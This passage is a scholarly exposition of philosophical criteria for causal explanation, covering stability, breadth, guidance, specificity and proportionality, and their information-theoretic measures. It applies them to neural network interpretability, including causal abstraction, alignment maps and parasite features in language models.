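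## The arguments for stability and specificity

Disabling the name mover heads in GPT-2 small would shrink the lead of "Mary" far more if the model had no backup heads. A claim about the name movers and this lead does not mention the backups, so their presence is one of the claim's background circumstances. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, follow Woodward in defining a background circumstance as any possible state of affairs that the values of the cause and effect variables leave open. A relationship is stable to the extent that it continues to hold when such circumstances change.

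Woodward's minimal condition for causation requires very little stability, because an intervention on the cause needs to change the effect in some background circumstances, not all. Pressing the gas pedal therefore causes a car to accelerate, even though it would do nothing if the pedal were disconnected. Some relationships that meet the condition are very fragile. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a person whose genes affect whether she can read, but only because her society is racist.

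There is no neutral way to count background circumstances, and Woodward gives more weight to those that people regard as salient or important. A claim that a relationship is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the relevant circumstances. Blanchard and colleagues note that the stability of two relationships is easy to compare only when one holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in others too. If the two sets of circumstances overlap only partly or not at all, comparing them may require a measure of how many circumstances each includes and how much those circumstances matter.

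Stability is easy to confuse with average strength and with invariance. Two causes can raise the probability of an effect equally on average, even if one works in every part of a population and the other works strongly in some parts and not at all in others. Woodward sometimes uses "invariance" to mean how well a relationship holds when an experimenter sets the cause itself to a wide range of values. For example, the pull of a spring increases in proportion to how far someone stretches it. An experimenter can test the invariance of this relationship by stretching the spring very far, and the stability of the relationship by heating the spring.

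### Breadth and guidance

Woodward illustrates stability with two examples. In the first, a certain gene makes people take risks, and a carrier goes bungee jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" seems a much better explanation than "the gene causes bungee jumping", because it holds wherever there is some risk to take, while the other holds only where people can afford to jump and have somewhere to do it. In the second, a man with a high level of low-density cholesterol has heart disease. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is more stable than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", because high-density cholesterol is largely harmless.

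Blanchard and colleagues argue that these improvements differ in kind. The claim about risk-taking has more *breadth*, because it holds wherever the claim about bungee jumping holds and in many other circumstances. The claim about low-density cholesterol has more *guidance*, meaning that it states a condition that the claim about high cholesterol depends on but omits. It has no more breadth, because high cholesterol causes heart disease in exactly the cases where the low-density kind does.

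Broad and narrow causal claims are useful for different purposes. Pregnancy can cause thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot, which can then cause pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis. Someone who wants to reduce embolisms across a whole population needs the broad claim that thrombosis causes them. Someone designing a test for pregnant women needs the narrower claim about the conditions under which pregnancy causes embolisms, even if it applies to few people.

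A claim that guides action better sometimes covers fewer cases. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with variant A of a gene. It cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, for reasons too intricate to describe. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers the variant-B patients who recover. The narrower claim "among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" excludes them, but a doctor can safely act on it. Which claim is better depends on whether the doctor cares more about curing patients or avoiding harm.

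The distinction also reveals a disagreement about what explanations are for. In 2003, Hitchcock and Woodward held that an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. Newton's laws explain the time an object takes to fall from the Tower of Pisa more deeply than Galileo's law of free fall does, because they also cover what would happen if the Earth had a different mass. As Blanchard and colleagues observe, this account favors guidance and has no place for breadth. The pregnancy explanation covers what would have happened without the pregnancy, and the thrombosis explanation covers what would have happened without the clot, so neither answers more questions than the other. An account by Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, on the most plausible reading, favors breadth instead of guidance, because it ranks explanations higher if the outcome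 would still have occurred in different surroundings. Blanchard and colleagues think a good theory should include both, but they do not try to prove it.

They also concede that breadth comes in two forms. The thrombosis claim covers the same effect in more circumstances, whereas the risk-taking claim covers more kinds of effect. They treat the two together because both show that the outcome was more or less bound to happen. But the difference matters for choosing a grain of explanation, because the risk-taking claim gains its stability by changing what is being explained. It does not explain why the carrier jumped off a platform rather than driving recklessly. Similarly, a claim about why GPT-2 outputs some name might hold on far more sentences than a claim about why it outputs "Mary", but it would not explain why the output is "Mary" rather than "John".

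Both virtues can justify opening a black box. Woodward argues that finding the steps between a cause and its effect often uncovers a broader relationship, as with thrombosis. Blanchard and colleagues reply that this can't be the only reason to look for the steps. When one neuron signals to another, it releases chemicals that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the other side. These chemicals hardly ever cross the gap unless a neuron has released them, so the later steps are no broader than the whole process. Knowing the steps still helps because it shows what could interrupt them, such as a drug that already occupies the receptors. In GPT-2 small, the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers has the breadth that Woodward describes, because two kinds of detector feed into it. If a circuit has only one route, knowing the steps along it may only show what could interrupt them.

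### Two senses of specificity

Woodward uses "specificity" for two different properties. One is fine-grained influence, an idea he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. A cause has it to the extent that:

- it has many possible states, and each leads to a single state of the effect;
- few of its states lead to the same state of the effect;
- most states of the effect are within its reach.

*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) analyzes a version of Woodward's radio example in which the dial has eight positions, each tuned to a different station, and the power switch has two. While the radio is on, a listener can choose among eight stations by turning the dial. With the dial in a given position, the switch offers only that station or silence. Both are causes of the sound, but the dial has much more influence over which sound the radio produces.

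Specificity in this sense depends on how finely we describe the effect. If the effect is whether the radio makes a sound, the dial has no influence on it. If the effect is which of two names GPT-2 ranks higher, a cause can have at most two distinguishable results, so detecting finer influence requires a finer measure, such as the logit difference.

In the other sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect and that effect has only one cause. Smoking and lung cancer are not specific to each other, because smoking has many other effects and asbestos can also cause lung cancer. A cause can be specific in one sense and not in the other. A light switch that controls just one lamp has a single effect but only two settings. If the radio dial also changed the room's temperature, it would still control the sound finely, but it would have two effects.

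Bourrat applies the one-to-one idea to the states of a single cause and a single effect. Each state of the cause must determine one state of the effect, and each state of the effect must come from one state of the cause. Calcott (2017) had argued that Woodward's analysis was missing a property called precision, and Bourrat replies that precision is only half of this requirement.

Moving from variables to states raises a difficulty because, as Bourrat notes, an analyst can often combine several variables into one, turning separate causes into values of a single cause. For example, smoking and asbestos can be treated as two causes of lung cancer or as two values of one variable, exposure to carcinogens. A cause's specificity may therefore depend on how the analyst defines the variables, and Bourrat's own measure assumes a particular grain of description. Researchers can calculate specificity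 at several grains and compare the results, but they need some other reason for choosing which grains to compare.

### DNA, polymerase and the choice of alternatives

Biologists wanted a notion of specificity because they give DNA a special role that is hard to justify by causation alone. Weber (2006) explains that Francis Crick's "central dogma" of molecular biology describes information flowing from DNA to RNA to protein. Some philosophers regard this "information" as only a metaphor, and developmental systems theorists go further and argue that DNA is one causal factor among many.

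Stegmann (2014), in *Causal control and genetic causation*, sets out the problem using the copying of DNA. A cell builds a new strand one base at a time, using an old strand as a template. An enzyme called polymerase joins each base to the new strand, adding adenine where the template has thymine. Without the thymine, the cell would have added a different base, and without the polymerase it would have added none. Both are causes by the minimal condition, so the problem is to explain why textbooks credit only the template with determining the sequence.

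Woodward answers by comparing how finely each cause controls its effect. He discusses transcription, in which a cell makes RNA from DNA, and changing the DNA sequence changes the RNA sequence in a correspondingly detailed way. Bacteria have only one kind of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that makes the RNA, and varying its concentration changes how fast the cell makes RNA but not which sequence it makes. The DNA is like the radio's dial, and the polymerase is like its switch. The contrast is less sharp in animals and plants, which have several RNA polymerases and also cut and rejoin RNA after making it. The molecules that control this splicing also have a fine-grained effect on the final sequence, so DNA is not the only specific cause of that sequence.

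The main objection is that this ranking depends on which alternatives one counts. Stegmann mentions that the new strand also depends on the rule for pairing bases. If thymine paired with thymine, the cell would add thymine where it now adds adenine. In nature the rule never varies, so its influence is negligible. But there are 24 ways to match four template bases one to one with four new bases, and a template that contains all four would give a different strand under each. If all 24 rules count as alternatives, the pairing rule is a specific cause of the sequence.

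*Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* replies that only biologically possible alternatives should count, not all physically or logically possible ones. Under that restriction, DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of the order of amino acids in a protein. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) shows that a list of alternatives is not enough to define specificity well, which also requires a probability for each state of the cause. A radio dial that its owner almost never moves accounts for little of the variation in what the radio plays, although it could account for a great deal.

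The reply works better for cells than for neural networks, because biology limits the alternatives for cells but not for networks. One option is to count only the activity that real text produces, weighted by how often it occurs. This would suit a question about what the model does in ordinary use, but not one about what someone could make it do by editing its activity. The same component could be highly specific for one question and not for the other, and both results could be correct.

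Stegmann adds that specificity doesn't capture everything people mean by control. In a music box, each peg on the cylinder determines one note, whatever the previous note was. In an electric bell, pressing the button closes a circuit, which lets a current flow. Every link in both devices could be perfectly specific, but each note has its own outside cause, while each event in the bell causes the next. A DNA template is like the cylinder. A language model writing a sentence is closer to the bell, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Changing one early token can therefore alter everything that follows, even if the cause of that token had a very specific immediate effect.

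### When the criteria disagree

The radio's switch is a more stable cause than its dial. Both need power and a working speaker, but turning the switch off silences the radio at every dial position, whereas turning the dial does nothing unless the switch is on. The switch therefore better explains why the radio is silent. But the dial gives much more control over what the radio plays, so it better explains why the radio is playing jazz.

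A cause can also give precise control in only one setting. Near one city, each position of a car radio's dial may bring in a particular station. A few hundred miles away, the same positions bring in other stations or static. The broad claim that the dial selects a frequency is still true, but the driver has to learn the local frequencies to find a favorite station.

Oxygen is a stable cause that lacks specificity in the one-to-one sense. Removing the oxygen around a match prevents it from lighting in almost any circumstances, but also puts out every other flame and suffocates anyone nearby. Bourrat suggests this may be partly why people say that striking the match lit it and treat the oxygen as a background condition. But low specificity is sometimes an advantage, as Woodward points out that smoking is an especially good target for public health because it has many effects and nearly all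 are bad.

None of these philosophers gives a rule for weighing the criteria against one another. Woodward prefers more proportional claims only when other things are equal, and he denies that stable or specific relationships are always more important than others. Blanchard and colleagues think the right balance between breadth and guidance depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Bourrat comes closest to a combined rule by using both senses of specificity together to separate instructive causes from permissive ones, but that rule does not cover stability or proportionality. Adding specificity does not answer Franklin-Hall's complaint about nearly vacuous explanations either, because the catch-all variable for Sophie's pecking is also specific in the one-to-one sense.

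We can still choose between two explanations without weighting the criteria when one is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. Low-density cholesterol is an example, although Blanchard and colleagues use it only to illustrate guidance. As a cause of heart disease, it matches total cholesterol in breadth and provides more guidance. It represents the dependence more fully, because the risk depends on the kind of cholesterol. It has more fine-grained influence, because the same total can go with different risks depending on the mixture. It is also at least as specific in the one-to-one sense, since changing the total can change either kind and so produce the effects of both. The finer description is better in this case, but Woodward holds that whether the more stable relationships are at a fine or a coarse level is always an empirical question.

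The more criteria there are, the less often one explanation beats another on all of them, and splitting stability and specificity into two criteria each raises the total from three to five. When neither of two explanations is better on every criterion, a researcher can still reject any third explanation that does worse than one of them on every criterion. The choice between the remaining two then depends on what the explanation will be used for.

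### Questions to ask of a network explanation

Suppose a researcher claims that the position signal from the S-inhibition heads steers GPT-2 small away from "John". The researcher could test by experiment whether this claim meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Question about the position signal |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Does the description of the signal capture every difference in it that changes which name the model prefers? |
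| Breadth | On which other sentences, and with which other components disabled, does changing the signal still change the preference? |
| Guidance | Does the explanation state the conditions under which changing the signal has no effect? |
| Fine-grained influence | How many different results can an experimenter produce by giving the signal different values? |
| One cause, one effect | What else changes when the signal changes, and what else could change the preference in the same way? |

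To answer the question about breadth, the researcher first has to choose the circumstances, which could include new names, new sentence patterns, damage elsewhere in the network, or other networks. Including other networks favors coarse descriptions, because a claim about head 9.9 of GPT-2 small does not apply to a model with one layer, whereas "discard the repeated name" might. The researcher should also look at each sentence pattern separately, because a signal with a moderate effect on every pattern can have the same average effect as one with a huge effect on half of them and none on the rest.

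Redundancy affects several of the answers because the backup heads make the link between the name movers and the output unstable, and the output is not tied to a single cause. Woodward observes that a combination of causes can be related to an effect in a much more stable and specific way than any of them is alone. The researcher should therefore ask the same questions about the name movers and backups as a group before concluding that attention heads are the wrong unit.

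A language model does so many things that researchers cannot test the position signal for every other effect. Testing it on a few unrelated tasks could show that it is not specific, but could not rule out effects on other tasks. A researcher who wants to claim specificity therefore has to name the behaviors tested, just as a claim of stability has to name the circumstances.

Low specificity may also result from how the network works rather than from a flaw in the explanation. If each attention head does several jobs, no accurate explanation in terms of whole heads will link one cause to one effect. A researcher who wants a one-to-one link would have to divide the network differently, for example into the separate signals that a head sends, and then test whether each signal has fewer effects than the whole head.

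## Measuring the criteria and mapping between levels

Several of the questions about the position signal are about amounts, such as how many different results an experimenter can produce with it. Philosophers of biology measure such amounts in bits, the unit of information theory. A researcher can use their formulas to calculate how much a coarse description gains or loses, but must first choose an effect and decide how often each state of the cause occurs.

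### Information under intervention

The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, two fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X.

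Knowing X can reduce uncertainty about Y even if X has no effect on Y. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle. Griffiths and colleagues therefore ask what someone learns when an intervention sets X and so disconnects it from its own causes. With a hat to mark the intervention, their measure is

I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

This quantity, mutual causal information, is the number of bits by which learning how the intervention set the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. It is zero for the barometer and the storm.

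A tiny network with a redundant part shows how the measure works. Neurons a and b each have the value 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. An experimenter sets each neuron by tossing a fair coin. Y is then 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so

H(Y) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits

The two neurons together determine Y, so the pair carries all 0.811 bits. If neuron a is 1, Y must be 1, but if a is 0, Y depends on the toss for b, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so a alone carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

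A coarser description of the pair uses one variable, C = a OR b, which is 0 if both neurons are off and 1 otherwise. C also carries 0.811 bits about Y. The pair has 2 bits of entropy, so someone who knows Y still lacks 2 − 0.811 = 1.189 bits about the pair, such as which neurons were on. These bits are idle because they make no difference to Y, and C leaves them out.

Redundancy appears in these numbers too. The two neurons' individual contributions add up to about 0.62 bits, which is about 0.19 short of the 0.811 bits. Neuron a carries a full bit if b stays at 0 but nothing if b stays at 1.

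### Missing bits and idle bits

Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that earlier formulas mostly captured only one of the two senses of specificity. Mutual causal information measures how much influence a cause has over its effect. To measure how closely cause and effect match one to one, he uses the variation of information:

VI(Y; X̂) = H(Y | X̂) + H(X̂ | Y)

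The first term measures how uncertain the effect remains once the cause is known, and the second measures detail in the cause that makes no difference to the effect. The sum is zero only if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect.

In the example, VI is zero for C and 1.189 bits for the pair, all of them idle. It is also 1.189 bits for neuron a alone, of which 0.5 are missing and 0.689 idle. The raw sum can therefore be the same for a description that only has too much detail and one that also omits something important. Bourrat suggests dividing VI by the joint entropy of cause and effect to compare variables with different numbers of values. This gives 0.594 for the pair and 0.792 for neuron a, so the pair matches the effect better.

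Pocheville and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that the most proportional cause has as much mutual causal information as possible and as few idle bits as possible. Gebharter and his co-author Markus Eronen combine the two aims in a single ratio, and use another ratio for influence:

proportionality = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

specificity = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y)

Here "specificity" means fine-grained influence, the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes. The proportionality ratio equals 1 minus Bourrat's normalized variation of information, so it also measures one-to-one specificity. The ratio corresponds closely to Woodward's original condition (P). Reducing the missing bits helps satisfy clause (a), which concerns accuracy, and reducing the idle bits helps satisfy clause (b), which concerns irrelevant detail.

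| Description of the cause | Bits about Y | Missing bits | Idle bits | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron a alone | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| The pair (a, b) | 0.811 | 0 | 1.189 | 1 | 0.41 |
| C = a OR b | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C's perfect score is trivial, because C has the same definition as Y. In any deterministic system, a variable that sorts the states of the cause by their effects has a proportionality of 1. The formula therefore makes proportionality precise but does not answer Franklin-Hall's objection.

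### Coarse causes can tie but not win

Gebharter and Eronen apply these ratios to an old dispute about whether a mental state can have causal powers that its neural realizer lacks. Let A be the coarse cause, X the fine states that realize it, and B the effect. They show that

specificity(B; Â) ≤ specificity(B; X̂)

The state of X determines the state of A, and A can influence B only through X, so grouping the states of X can lose information about B but cannot add any.

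A coarse cause can still be more proportional than a finer one. In one of their numerical examples, four equally likely neural states realize two mental states, with two neural states for each. The neural states that realize one mental state produce an effect with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those that realize the other both produce it with a probability of 0.2. The mental state is slightly more proportional to the effect than the neural state (0.085 against 0.069) because it omits detail that makes no difference to the effect. But it is less specific (0.158 against 0.195) because it treats a 0.5 chance and a 0.8 chance as the same.

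They conclude that proportionality cannot make a coarse explanation better than a fine one. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, a better explanation answers more what-if questions, and specificity measures how well we can answer them by knowing the cause. A coarse explanation can therefore equal a fine one but never surpass it. They also consider proportionality a poor guide to causal power because it is symmetric, giving as much weight to inferring the cause from the effect as to inferring the effect from the cause. They set aside practical advantages of coarse explanations, such as being easier to compute with.

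For the coarse cause to be as specific as the fine one, conditional irrelevance has to hold, which now becomes an equation:

I(B; X̂ | Â) = 0

The equation holds when the fine state gives no information about the effect beyond what the coarse state gives. This is true for C in the OR network, but Gebharter and Eronen expect the equation to fail often in brains. If one realizer of a mental state leads to the next mental state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.69, the fine state carries extra information. So many causes interact in a brain that such small differences are probably common. The coarse cause could still be more proportional, but only measurement can show how often that happens.

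The two ratios can rank descriptions of a neural network in opposite orders. No description scores higher on specificity than a complete list of activations, but any description that omits only idle bits scores higher than the list on proportionality. A researcher has to decide whether idle detail is a defect before choosing between the ratios, so the ratios cannot settle that question. Woodward's revised condition (P\*) no longer penalizes idle detail, so it relies on specificity alone, as Gebharter and Eronen point out.

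### How often each state occurs

Griffiths and colleagues point out that specificity requires a probability for each state of the cause. The choice of probabilities has large effects even in the OR network. If each neuron were on only 1% of the time, with the wiring unchanged, Y would be 1 about 2% of the time, and the pair would carry 0.14 bits about Y instead of 0.811.

A change of distribution can even make the coarse description seem more informative than the fine one. If the experimenter sets C to 0 and 1 equally often, C carries 1 bit, while the pair carries only 0.811 bits when its four states are equally likely. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues built a theory called causal emergence on comparisons like this. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual causal information of a description when its own possible states are equally likely. When the coarse description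 scores higher, Hoel concludes that it captures causal structure that the fine description does not.

Critics object that the two scores come from different experiments. To make C equally likely to be 0 or 1, the experimenter must turn both neurons off half the time and use each of the other three settings one sixth of the time. The pair then also carries 1 bit. C loses its advantage because Gebharter and Eronen's inequality applies whenever both descriptions share one distribution.

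One argument for equal probabilities is that they describe the mechanism itself rather than how often its surroundings produce each state. But probabilities that are equal over the four fine states are unequal over the two coarse ones, so preferring equal probabilities doesn't determine which distribution to use. Comparing C with the pair is fair only if both use the same frequencies, and in that case C can at most match the pair's information while carrying fewer idle bits.

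### A different explanandum

The best grain also depends on the effect. Suppose the researcher wants to explain the margin, a + b, instead of whether the output is on. The margin is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it has 1.5 bits of entropy. The pair carries all 1.5 bits, but C carries only 0.811 because it doesn't distinguish one active neuron from two.

The description that was ideal for Y is now too coarse, but the pair is still too fine. The pair has 0.5 idle bits, which specify which neuron is on when only one is. The ideal variable is the number of active neurons, which has three values and no idle bits. For the original output Y, however, that count would include an idle distinction between one and two active neurons.

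Gebharter and Eronen find a similar reversal in a model with four fine states and two coarse ones. The coarse cause is perfectly proportional to an effect with two values, while the fine cause scores 0.5. For an effect with four values, the scores are reversed. In GPT-2 small, which name gets the higher logit is like the output Y, and the size of the difference is like the margin. A signal that fully accounts for which name gets the higher logit may account for only part of the difference.

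### Matching an algorithm to a network

Each calculation above involves a single cause and a single effect. An algorithm has several steps, and saying that a network carries it out means claiming that something inside the network corresponds to each step. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such claims are true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have every weight, but still need to know when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of those facts.

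The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for calculating every variable from others. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

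Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two verdicts. In a small network that they built by hand, two hidden units handle the first pair, whose objects x₁ and x₂ are each coded as 0 or 1:

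h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the objects match, both units are 0. If they differ, exactly one unit is 1, and which one depends on the order of the objects. τ maps equal values of h₁ and h₂ to "same" and unequal values to "different", so two states of the network realize "different". The later layers use only the sum h₁ + h₂, so it makes no difference which of the two occurs, and conditional irrelevance holds by construction. Causal abstraction requires something similar at every step of the algorithm, whereas Woodward's condition concerns one chosen effect.

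Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this puzzle, they could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They succeeded after applying an **alignment map**, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. Here, a rotation was enough. A rotation loses no information because it is reversible. The researcher simplifies afterwards, by merging states that share a coordinate value or ignoring some coordinates.

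Distributed alignment search is a common way to find such a map. It trains the map until interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Patching a single neuron is often the special case in which the map leaves the coordinates unchanged.

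The interventions themselves are called interchange interventions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example from two-digit addition, where a network might keep track of whether to carry a one:

1. The network processes 27 + 64. The ones digits sum to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. It separately processes 18 + 11, where the carry is 0.
3. The experimenter converts both internal states with the alignment map and replaces the carry coordinate from 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11.
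4. The experimenter converts the edited state back and lets the network finish.

If the coordinate represents the carry, the network should now answer 81. **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the proportion of such swaps on test examples in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A high score resembles evidence for conditional irrelevance. Many different sums have a carry of 0, and if the transplanted coordinate has the same effect whichever sum it comes from, any remaining differences in its value do not matter. But the test is weaker than Woodward's definition because it uses only states that actual inputs produce, and an average can hide exceptions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of error that researchers can calculate by choosing an intervention on the algorithm and averaging over the corresponding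 interventions on the network. This checks the different realizers directly, but the result again depends on how often the researcher samples each one.

Agreement between the models also does not by itself locate a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that to find where the network represents the carry, a researcher must also assign separate parts of the network to separate variables of the algorithm.

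### When any map is allowed

A high accuracy means less if the alignment map is very flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as is true of texts.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activity.
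- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can compute the algorithm itself. Each internal state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can work out the value of the algorithm's variable. Every output can be reached from some internal state, so the map can also turn the swapped value into a state that yields the answer the algorithm requires. The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the paper compares the map to an extreme form of overfitting.

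Untrained networks fall outside the theorem because they do not solve the task, but experiments gave the same result for them. The researchers used indirect object identification and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The sentence about Mary and John is an ABBA sentence if A is Mary. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a neural network as the alignment map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights.

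The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be matched to them, though less accurately after training than before. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including the start. High matching accuracy therefore cannot show that a model has learned the algorithm.

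Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers. On the puzzle about pairs, rotations worked less well in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier ones, which made the algorithm's variables seem harder to extract there. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights. However, accuracy stayed at around 50% under every map for one algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable. Further experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small to extract that object, so the experiments did not achieve the theorem's result for every algorithm.

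The result closely resembles the vacuous disjunctive cause. One can match pecking perfectly by defining its cause as whatever conditions lead to pecking, and one can match an algorithm perfectly by defining "the network has registered ABBA" as whatever states, under the map, lead to the answers that the algorithm gives for ABBA. The fit comes from the definition, so it is no evidence about the pigeon or the network. Intermediate steps add the requirement that each variable respond correctly to its own interventions, but this excludes almost nothing when the map is unrestricted.

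### What could justify a restriction

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a different form of this problem. They argued that on a naive theory of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always pair the object's states with the computation's. David Chalmers replied that separate parts of the object must correspond to separate parts of the computation and stand in the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies to a definition that already includes causal requirements.

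They still see some value in the unrestricted maps. The proof in effect gives a method for controlling a network through an algorithm's variables, and control is much of what interventionists want from an explanation. If the aim were to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to say what more anyone could ask for.

Researchers usually want more, because they observe only a sample of a system's behavior and hope to predict the rest. Suppose a child solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces. If she is using the general algorithm, she should also solve it with up and down arrows, as long as she can tell them apart. This prediction depends on her treating the pairs of arrows as further cases of "same" and "different". A network is unlikely to generalize to new objects in this way if its supposed "same" state exists only under a contrived map. Geiger, Harding and Icard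 therefore justify restrictions on maps on the grounds that they help with prediction.

The evidence so far supports them. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible map on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices in a different currency. In the previous section's terms, a good map has breadth, meaning that the match still holds on new inputs. The justification for a map therefore depends on which new inputs matter, just as any claim of stability depends on the circumstances chosen.

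The most popular restriction is to linear maps, which include rotations. A common argument for this restriction is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. But a linear search would miss a variable stored in another form, as some variables are in small recurrent networks. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in a pretrained large language model. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own performance during training, which makes them look more trustworthy than flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they have no formal argument for it. The accuracy of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's own score on the task.

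A researcher could instead choose the map before running any test. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by keeping some of a network's activations and mapping each to itself, so there is no learned map to overfit. However, the researcher must then choose the units of explanation in advance. At its extreme, this approach becomes trivial in the opposite way, because a circuit is always a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an interpretation as not very useful.

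### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. Their example is an absurd rule of grammar on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent English model follows it. But suppose that a model's state contains two numbers, one that records the subject's gender and has no effect on the verb, and one that makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both of these subjects are singular:

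man = (−3, −1)  
woman = (3, −1)

An alignment map can use the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a coordinate. A state's position along this direction is the average of its two numbers, which is −2 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Moving the "man" state to the position of "woman" adds 3 to both numbers, giving (0, 2). The second number is now above zero, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

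The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that, under certain conditions on how well the states separate, an invertible linear map can link any direction that distinguishes the inputs to any direction that steers the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In experiments, they produced the false gender rule in a Pythia model with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

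A researcher would never propose that rule, but the carry in addition is a serious hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet rotations fail to find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map did find a coordinate that changed the tens digit as predicted. Several signs suggest that this coordinate is a parasite too:

- The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer by 10. For genuine agreement between a subject and its verb, the corresponding directions line up.
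- When the researchers removed the two-dimensional space containing the coordinate, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- The same method could link the carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm would predict.

Editing a feature can be enough to control an output even if the model does not need that feature when it runs normally. Ablating the feature can test whether the model needs it. The small loss of accuracy after ablation is strong evidence that the model does not use this coordinate to add, but it is not proof, because the model may have backups. The model could also still have a carry variable stored in a form that no linear map can reach.

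## Human judgments and explanatory purposes

A coarse description loses nothing if the details it omits make no difference to the effect. Most everyday causal claims don't meet that standard. The number of cigarettes a person smokes and the amount of tar in them both affect the risk of lung cancer, yet people simply say "smoking causes lung cancer". Explanations of neural networks omit details of this kind too, since almost any change inside GPT-2 small slightly alters the probability of "Mary". So someone has to decide how much difference-making detail an explanation may omit.

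### Lossy compression

The philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo pose this problem for Woodward in a Brains Blog post, *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. They describe "smoking causes lung cancer" as lossy compression, a simplification that loses some information about the effect. A claim about smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years would capture more of what the risk depends on, so proportionality counts against the simpler claim that nearly everyone uses.

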